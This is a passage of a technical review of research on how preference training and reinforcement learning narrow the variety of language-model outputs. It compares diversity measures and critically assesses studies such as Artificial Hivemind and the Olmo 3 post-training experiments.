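*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which also ran the test of metaphors about time, collected many ratings of the same pairs of answers to open-ended questions and found that people often disagreed about which was better. Reward models also matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people. The study doesn't show that pooling these conflicting ratings made compromise answers win, and that link still rests mainly on the theory.

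### Does RLHF reward low variance?

RLHF maximises average reward, so its objective favours a reliably acceptable answer over one that might be brilliant or terrible only when the reliable answer has the higher average. A common explanation for bland answers, that RLHF penalises variance, is therefore wrong as a description of the objective. Suppose a safe answer always scores 0.6, while a bold one scores 0.9 with a probability of 0.6 and zero otherwise. The bold answer averages 0.54, so the objective favours the safe one. If the bold answer's chance of success rises to 0.7, its average becomes 0.63 and the objective favours it instead, even though it is still a gamble.

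That calculation treats an answer's value to readers as its reward. But a reward model learns only from which answer won each comparison. In the original example, the bold answer is better than the safe one 60% of the time. If raters choose accordingly, the reward model scores the bold answer about 0.4 points higher, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives it 98% of the time, even though its average value is lower.

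The error can also go the other way. If the bold answer is worth 2 with a probability of 0.4 and nothing otherwise, it averages 0.8, above the safe answer's 0.6, but it loses 60% of the comparisons. The reward model would score the safe answer higher, and a developer might well conclude that RLHF is averse to risk.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the general pattern through Borda count, which scores an answer by the share of other answers that each rater likes less, averaged across raters. A rater who thinks an answer is wonderful adds hardly more to its score than one who thinks it is very good, so extreme reactions count for less than they would in an average of how much each rater values the answer.

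In one simulation, each possible answer had a number from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an answer below 0.8 at its number. Half the raters valued an answer above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half valued it at nothing, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores followed Borda count, which ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and this penalised the divisive answers heavily. The best divisive answer, with an average value of 1, wins 55% of its comparisons, while an answer worth 0.5 to everybody wins 60%. The claim about low variance is right in effect here, because disagreement among raters lowers an answer's score even though the objective contains no penalty for variance.

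RLHF can favour answers that some people strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority from poorer families urgently need that information. Each student's preference carries the same weight in the comparisons, however strong it is, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out, even though this serves the poorer students very badly.

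"Variance" in these arguments sometimes means the variety of a model's own answers, which RLHF with a small β does tend to remove. One proposed alternative is to train the model to imitate only answers that people rated well. Suppose two answers are equally common, and people rate one good 60% of the time and the other 54%. Imitating the well-rated samples would produce a 53–47 split, while RLHF with rewards of 0.60 and 0.54 and β = 0.02 would produce a 95–5 split. But imitation doesn't guarantee variety in practice. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, the model that strongly preferred 97, partly on highly rated samples.

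Another informal argument is that rating answers on a single scale of goodness reduces their variety. A base model can continue a text for many purposes, such as amusing, informing or provoking the reader. If raters judge only which answer is better overall, training may remove answers written for purposes that score poorly on that scale. Asking raters separately whether an answer is interesting, accurate or helpful might preserve more variety.

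Siththaranjan and colleagues support part of this argument by showing that combining two kinds of judgment in one score can blur a distinction that raters made clearly. They trained reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, comparisons about harmlessness, or both, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model.

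Rating answers separately for interest, accuracy and helpfulness would not preserve variety by itself. If a developer adds the ratings together, the model is again trained on a single score, which narrows its answers in the same way. Separate ratings help only if the balance between these qualities can change from one answer to another, for instance because the user asks for one of them or because training varies the weight given to each rating.

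## How much variety do trained models lose?

The theory predicts that preference training with a small β will narrow a model's answers, but we have to measure a particular model to find out how much variety it has lost. The result depends on what counts as a difference, because two replies can express the same idea in completely different words, or the reverse.

### Four ways to measure variety

The simplest way to measure variety is to divide the number of distinct word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of sequences. Suppose a model gives three metaphors: "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver". Counting single words, six of the 12 are distinct, so the set scores 50%. "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water" and "Each moment drifts downstream" have no words in common and score 100%, although all three compare time to moving water. In practice, researchers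 also count longer sequences and correct for the length of the answers.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. For example, if two of three answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.70 each to the third, the average is 0.78 and the distance is 0.22.

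The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. When any two answers are either identical or completely different, it depends only on each answer's share, p:

effective number = exp(−Σ p · log p)

Four equally common jokes score 4. The four coffee jokes with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% score 3.6. If the most likely joke rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, the score drops to 1.2. For answers that are partly alike, the score applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, each divided by the number of answers. For two answers with similarity s, these values are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the pair counts as two answers at s = 0, 1.5 at s = 0.7 and one at s = 1.

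The branching factor is the effective number of next tokens that a model chooses between at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculate it from H, the entropy of the whole answer, and N, the number of tokens:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

A model that always has two equally likely next tokens has a branching factor of 2. Over ten tokens it can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely answers.

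### Why the measures disagree

Suppose one model tells four equally likely jokes of 20 tokens each, and the first token determines which joke it tells. Its branching factor is the 20th root of 4, or 1.07. Another model always tells the same 20-token joke, but has two equally likely options at each of ten tokens. Its branching factor is higher, at 1.41, even though it tells only one joke. Something similar happened in GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, where variety in meaning fell while variety in word sequences rose.

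Even a single measure can give very different results for the same data, depending on which answers are included. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when the data included 132 answers that offered several metaphors, but 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave only one.

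They also collected metaphors on eleven other topics. Time was the least varied of the twelve when measured by the average similarity of one model's answers, but among the most varied when measured by how many independent directions the embeddings spread in. The two measures disagree because most answers about time are close to the river metaphor, while the small differences between them go in many directions.

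Embedding similarity, the most common measure in this research, is only a rough guide to how similar people find two answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of meaning was 0.42. It rose to 0.61 when the same embedding model compared the answers sentence by sentence. For form, which includes length, lists and headings, the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

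### The same model before and after training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a model now several generations old, to summarise Reddit posts. They used SFT first and then RLHF at β = 0.05, and compared the model before and after RLHF. They also tested best-of-N, which requires no further training. It draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

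For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, in word sequences and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. This result is weak evidence against a loss of variety, because good summaries of the same post should seldom contradict one another even when they vary in other ways.

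Kirk and colleagues also measured variety across posts, using one summary of each. The RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model, which they interpret as a sign that RLHF gives a model a style that persists across prompts. Best-of-N was about as varied across posts as SFT, or more so, and they conclude that the reward model's preferences can't fully explain RLHF's drop in variety. But picking the best of 16 summaries can make a given summary at most 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning can exceed that limit, so the same preferences could have had a much larger effect on the RLHF model.

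When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the variety of summaries for a given post fell. This conflicts with the theory, in which a larger β should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Their training runs may have stopped short of the optimum, but that wouldn't explain why variety fell instead of rising.

In initial experiments on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between training methods. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked badly on these longer answers. Their evidence that RLHF reduces variety therefore comes from one task with short outputs, summarization, although OPT models, from another family, showed the same trends on it at several sizes. With GPT-4 as the judge, the less varied RLHF summaries beat the reference summaries more often than SFT summaries did.

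Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, drawing 50 samples per prompt on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories. Post-training typically divided the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by two to five. At the start of an answer the drop could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. This would explain why changing the temperature or other sampling settings has so little effect on a chatbot's answers.

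The branching factor also falls as an answer gets longer, even in base models, so a model that writes more can look narrower on average. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the models at the same positions in their answers. But their post-trained models had been through instruction tuning as well as RLHF, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A low branching factor at the start of an answer may mostly reflect a stock opening such as "Sure". When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, the base models' branching factor fell too. The researchers suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. Some of the lost variety was also useless, such as text that doesn't answer the prompt.

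Preference training can also make different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared models from two open post-training recipes, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers to the same prompt fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The answers also overlapped more in wording and sentence-level content, but the models grew further apart in how they used headings and how they opened and closed answers. The Allen Institute for AI developed both recipes, so the convergence could come from similar preference data and may not occur between models from rival companies.

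### Finished models compared with people and with search

Most studies of repetitive answers test only finished models, so they can't tell which stage of training caused the repetition.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of this kind, Jiang's team took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every query 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

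The paper compares these figures with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but such pairs usually answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for these pairs, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs above 0.8 are therefore two to three times as common as in the fairer baseline, a much smaller excess than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

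Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that metaphors about time fall into two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Jiang's team gave them 2,150 answers from a different pool of 43 models. About 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and many other comparisons appeared occasionally. The answers therefore had one dominant idea rather than two, which hardly makes them more varied.

Neither paper has a usable human baseline. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a thousand people asked for a metaphor for time might also give many of the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers their human participants submitted.

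*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) took its human baseline from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a shared prompt. For each of 44 prompts, the study used two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer had much chance to react to the other. Ten models each wrote two stories from the same prompts. Judges read a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference.

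Human judges assessed 100 of these sets. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from another model and a person, they chose the other model's story 91% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were by people, they still chose the model's story 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such sets. An automatic method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time then judged 53,240 sets. A human story was closer to another human story than to a model's in only 31% of cases. For most models, the corresponding figure for two stories by the same model was between 80 and 90%.

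D K and Hatzel think human stories are closer to frontier models' stories than to each other because these models write something like the average story. In the same way, the centre of a circle is nearer to any point on the rim than most other points on the rim are. In a stricter test that kept only confident judgments, a human story was judged closer to another human story than to a frontier model's story 7% of the time. The figure was 50% for small OLMo models, because their stories resembled one another but not human ones.

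Two people's answers will usually differ more than two answers from the same program, so we should expect some of the similarity among a single model's answers. The 91% figure is stronger evidence of sameness because it compares different models.

The study also compared versions of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training. Of all ten models, the SFT version wrote stories that were the least similar to one another, at 63%, while the two versions trained further with DPO and reinforcement learning were more repetitive. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the SFT version noticeably more varied but barely affected the other two. The base model couldn't write coherent stories, so the study doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

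*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) offers a more direct clue to the cause. It analyzes 20,000 stories sampled from four models using five prompts. Words from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the jobs of clockmaker and librarian. These words are uncommon in published literature and pre-training data, but they occur in preference data that current models have probably all used. Stories about lighthouses are infrequent even in post-training data, so training would have had to amplify them a great deal. Such amplification fits the mathematics of a small β, but matching words in the data to words in the output doesn't establish which training step was responsible.

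Outside fiction, *Argument Collapse* (2026) argues that language models make long-form public debate more uniform. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, and another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. The researchers counted claims that implied each other as one, then calculated the effective number of different claims on each topic.

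Comparing samples of equal size would have understated the gap in variety between narrow and broad models, because a hundred claims might include almost everything a narrow model would produce on a topic but miss most of what a broader one could. Wright and colleagues therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's range they had seen, then cut the samples down until each covered the same proportion of its model's range.

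Every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The search sample was less complete than the models' samples, so the true gap is probably wider. Letting a model consult web pages before answering made its claims more varied. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. But the score counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the extra variety in small models and in the web pages may be mistakes.

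### Are newer models more varied?

Wright and colleagues found that the variety of models' claims rose substantially over three years. The trend held in most of the model families they tested, including those from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not in Alibaba's Qwen.

Qiu and colleagues found that individual models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026. They took one release a year from each of five families of open models, collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts, and compared the answers on 25 measures of content and form. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between different models' answers changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those, so by most measures the models grew less like one another.

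Whether different models' answers are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between their answers fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and their ways of ending an answer diverged by 169%.

To compare measures, Qiu and colleagues put them all on a common scale. A score of 1 means that another model's answers are as close to a model's own as its repeated answers are to one another, and 0 means that they are no closer than randomly paired answers. Across 18 recent models, the average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, which gives

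(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

The sentence-by-sentence score was also high, at 0.81, but a standard measure of shared wording gave only 0.34, and closing phrases scored 0.10. Switching from one chatbot to another will therefore often produce a similar answer in different words, so someone who wants a new idea gains less from switching than the difference in wording suggests.

Growing variety in claims and growing repetition within a model may be compatible, because Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 different ways, while Qiu and colleagues repeated identical prompts. A newer model could give almost the same answer whenever it gets the same question and still bring up different facts when the wording changes. Testing this would require both kinds of prompt on the same models. Training data, model size and post-training methods also changed between releases, so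 neither trend shows whether RLHF itself now removes more or less variety than it used to.

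## Which stage of training removes the variety, and does it remove errors or good answers?

It is easy to blame the wrong stage of training for a loss of variety, as the early case of text-davinci-002 shows.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Janus wrote in 2022, describes repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model that was not trained with RLHF. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data in a "similar but slightly different" method that involved imitating highly rated samples. Asked "are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When Janus edited the reply partway through, the model usually carried on sensibly from the edit and then came back to much the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Janus discussed such habits as effects of RLHF with dozens of people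 over several months, and nobody objected.

The comparison was also flawed because Janus used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002. Some of the difference between the two models Janus compared may therefore have existed before any tuning.

RLHF can also cause this collapse, even though the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 mostly avoided it. Janus describes a summarising model that OpenAI had trained too hard against its reward model. Its summaries of Reddit posts followed a single template, which included misspellings such as "postponees". So both imitation and reinforcement learning can produce a stereotyped model, and the question is how much each contributes in practice.

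*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure how each training stage affects variety in a controlled series of models. SFT and reward-based training had different effects, which also depended on whether the researchers measured the spread of next-token predictions or the variety of whole answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that earlier studies disagreed, attributing the loss of variety to DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks and SFT for reasoning. Those studies used different models and data, which could explain the disagreement.

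### One base model, three lines of training

Karouzos and colleagues followed one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through several kinds of post-training. Its developer publishes checkpoints from each stage, and they tested 13 of them on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. For each prompt they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and measured variety mainly by embedding distance.

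The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly, and its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then used DPO and RLVR. In a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

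The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety. For Think, the researchers removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happens at SFT, while Instruct's is spread over SFT and DPO. In both, the effective number of different answers among the 16 falls from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8.

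Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines which stage of training removes the variety. Two related teacher models write similar solutions, so a model that imitates them closely will write equally uniform ones. If the training examples are more varied, the model has more variety left for DPO to remove.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Think had already lost 62 points by then, so the second round of SFT raised variety by about 24 points, and the −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds. Instruct's examples also leave out the reasoning and include calls to software functions, so the number of teachers isn't the only difference between the two sets. A proper test would train copies of one base model on examples from two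 teachers and from ten, and keep everything else the same.

The order of the stages also affects how much loss each one appears to cause. When DPO began, Think had only 38 points of variety left and Instruct had 62. DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think and more than a third of what remained in Instruct. If DPO had come first, it might have removed much of the variety that SFT removed.

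The averages also hide large differences between tasks, as these results for Instruct show.

| Task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

Even in the Instruct line, SFT reduced variety more than DPO did on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories and contested questions, where variety matters most. DPO caused the largest loss of variety on some summaries and on predicting what a program will do. On GSM8K, DPO increased variety, but RLVR then removed more than DPO had added, perhaps because rewarding correct answers favoured the most common way of reaching them.

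This study doesn't include RLHF with a reward model. Its reinforcement learning stage is RLVR without a KL penalty, and DPO is the stage most similar to RLHF. The small changes at the last stage are therefore weak evidence about RLHF, which did reduce variety after SFT when Kirk and colleagues tested it on summaries.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that developers should skip SFT and DPO. Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little in other ways, and a model that has hardly changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, these RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In judged comparisons, their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while Think's and Instruct's won 97% of the time.

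Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that removing the KL penalty could help preserve variety. None of their reinforcement learning runs used the penalty, so they could not compare results with and without it.

### Is the written reasoning to blame?

The researchers tested whether Think's answers are uniform because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section into the prompt, which made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On most tasks variety stayed about as low as before, but accuracy fell, by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers conclude that variety did not recover on any task and that the narrowing is in the trained weights.

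Their own figures for summaries contradict the second claim. Without the reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, over 90% of the base model's distance. It more than doubled on one set of news summaries and nearly doubled on another.

The summaries also became much worse. The share of Reddit summaries that a language model judged better than a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore be bad summaries, and the same could be true of the variety that training removed.

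### Separating errors from good answers

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. If training only removes errors, variety falls among all the answers but not among the correct ones, whereas it falls among both if training also narrows the range of good answers.

On HumanEval, for example, the distance among all answers fell by 0.318, from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.032, from 0.123 to 0.091. So about a tenth of the lost variety was among correct programs, and the rest came from removing faulty ones.

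Karouzos and colleagues report that this "genuine" narrowing made up 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 57 to 64% in mathematics. They put its share at 38% on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and below 10% on HumanEval. They conclude that post-training removes both errors and good answers, in proportions that depend on the task.

The MBPP figure looks too low. In the paper's appendix, the average distance between Instruct's programs fell by 0.222 overall and by 0.138 among correct ones, which makes the genuine share 62%. The structure of the correct programs also suggests that the figure is too low. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, their average difference on MBPP fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

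The HumanEval figure is also uncertain because the base model solved few of the problems. Its reported success rate is 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Variety among correct answers can be measured only when at least two of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, so the base model's figure covers only the few problems it solved more than once. The trained models' figures include many harder problems, which may allow a different range of solutions.

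"Correct" also means different things on different tasks. IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format, and an answer can follow them and still be useless. Some of the 83% may be bad answers that passed the check. On GSM8K, all correct answers to a problem reach the same number, so the variety lost is in the method or explanation. The base model's correct solutions already varied little, with an effective number of only 1.7, compared with between 1.3 and 1.6 for the trained models.

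### When repeated answers make voting useless

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer is a common way to improve accuracy, but it helps less when the answers are less varied. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and its wrong answers are scattered, the most frequent of 16 answers will almost always be right. If another model gets 60% of questions right but gives the same answer every time, asking repeatedly leaves its accuracy at 60%.

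On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%, partly because Think had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model without its reasoning, whose correct solutions were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

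They credit the variety of the correct solutions, but a vote counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to a problem share the same one. Voting helps when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. A model that varies its correct solutions probably varies its errors too, which would explain the pattern even if the variety of correct solutions had no effect. One answer from Think is still far more accurate than a vote among 16 answers from the base model.

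Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model, from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think and from 8.1% to 8.0% for Instruct. Voting picks the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If a model gives a misconception half the time and the truth 30% of the time, with its other answers scattered, a vote among 16 answers will pick the truth less than a fifth of the time.

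Narrowing can amplify such errors, as Karouzos and colleagues say, but these results don't show that it caused the harm, because the base model lost even more accuracy than Instruct did. The loss is clearer in pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct, which fell from 28.5% for the base model to about 19% for both trained models.

### Several views in one answer

Eight of the 15 tasks have no answer that a program can check, so the researchers could not separate errors from good answers on them. These include the contested questions from PRISM, where Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that much of the apparent loss on questions of this kind comes from removing poor answers and combining the good ones.

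One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, whose training included RLHF. It sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. It measured repetition by dividing the number of word stems that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. This score rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the forum questions.

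But the chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others. The base model usually answered a controversial question with either yes or no, while the chat model usually gave both sides. Suppose a base model gives an argument for yes in three of five samples and an argument for no in the other two, while a chat model gives both arguments every time. The chat model's answers look more uniform, but a person who asks once gets both arguments instead of one. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples give different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

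They then looked for useful information that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its content. Base model answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. In one of the paper's examples, the base model answered a question with a block of computer data.

This is good evidence that some of the lost variety was worthless, but weaker evidence that nothing valuable was lost, because GPT-4, itself a chat model, judged helpfulness. It may underrate good points that the base model words clumsily, or favor balanced answers like those it would give. The study also covered only small models and two sets of English questions.

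Giving both sides also has drawbacks. If 80% of a base model's sampled answers are yes, the split gives some idea of how likely yes is to be true, while a list of arguments for each side may not. Some questions also have only one good answer. The controversial set includes a question about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving both sides there is no better than a plain no. Text-davinci-002 even replied that whether bugs exist is up to the individual.

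Some kinds of variety also cannot fit into one answer. A model can list three arguments about a tax, but merging three short stories into one would lose what made each of them different. Lake and colleagues' explanation therefore suits requests for information and advice better than fiction, where Think and Instruct both lost 63% of the base model's variety.

A prompt can produce some of the same uniformity without any change to the model's weights. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model instructions and three example answers, its answers became more helpful and its repetition score rose to 0.23 and 0.24 on the two sets. Some of the apparent damage from training may therefore occur whenever a model answers as an assistant.

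With more elaborate prompts, the base model could imitate the chat model closely. On the forum questions, the closest of the base model's five attempts scored 0.33 for similarity to a chat answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two chat answers. But those prompts included a summary of the answer to be imitated, so the result shows only that the base model can write such answers and doesn't establish that it often would.

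### How varied should the answers be?

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, but a base model's variety includes a lot of nonsense. For some purposes, the variety among people is a better standard. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use it in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* and find that models can be too varied as well as too narrow.

Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, called the collision probability:

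C = Σ p(y)²

They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers match one another as often as people's do. A higher ratio means the model is too narrow, and a lower one means it is too varied. If people tell the four coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time, their collision probability is 30%. The narrowed model that tells one joke 97% of the time has a collision probability of 94%, so its ratio is 3.1. A model that tells all four equally often has a collision probability of 25% and a ratio of 0.83, so it is slightly too varied.

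Skobelev and colleagues use this measure to ask whether SFT on limited data makes a model narrow. For a single choice, such as the next token, let b be the average error in the model's probabilities across repeated training runs. The expected difference between the model's collision probability and the target's is

variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 · Σ p(y) · b(y)

where the variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one run to another. The first two terms can never be negative, so they push towards narrowness. The last can have either sign. If training always leaves the joke model at 25% for each joke, the variance is zero, the second term is 0.05 and the last is −0.10. The total is −0.05, which is the difference between 25 and 30%. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model.

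They also prove that the size of the difference can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of at most 0.01, for instance, guarantees that the two collision probabilities differ by no more than 0.1. A model that has learned the target distribution well enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety.

To test this on real data, the researchers trained four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large surveys of social and political attitudes. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to pick an answer as a member of it. Before this training, three models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model's ratio was close to 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey.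 But the smaller Qwen model got worse at first, when it had trained on only a small amount of data, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2.

On programming problems, the researchers compared the structural variety of the models' programs with that of human programs. Before SFT, the ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models below the human level and both Qwen models above it. SFT on human programs moved all four models closer to the human level.

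A model can have a ratio of 1 and still not give the right answers. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that says yes 40% of the time and no 60% of the time has the same collision probability as people do. The reported ratios are also medians, so a model's ratio can be close to 1 on a typical question and far from 1 on others.

These results fit the idea that Think lost so much variety at SFT because it was imitating two AI teachers, whose examples cover a much narrower range than those of thousands of survey respondents. The experiments did not test RLHF, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. RLHF trains a model toward a distribution that the reward has already sharpened, so collecting more human preferences can bring the model closer to that target without making it as varied as the people who supplied them.

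## Does reinforcement learning make models explore fewer solutions?

Exploration can mean the range of attempts a model makes during training, which limits what it can learn. It can also mean the range of problems the trained model can solve and the number of ways it can solve them. A narrower range of attempts during training is not always a loss, because a model that has learned a reliable method has less need to try others. Most of the evidence on both kinds of exploration comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, and from small open models.

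### How training runs out of new attempts

RLVR can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples. Under GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose a problem requires an approach that the model tries 5% of the time. About one in three groups of eight answers will include that approach. If training on other problems cuts the rate to 0.5%, only about one group in 25 will include it.

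Researchers track this loss through policy entropy, the average randomness of the model's next-token choices. It is zero when the model is always certain of the next token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred, so both measures changed little in the last two-thirds of training.

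Accuracy, R, and entropy, H, followed a simple curve:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. exp(H) is roughly the branching factor, or the number of plausible next tokens, and accuracy rises linearly as this number falls towards one. If a is 20 points and b is 70, for example, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1, and at most 50%, when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps to predict the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models, with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

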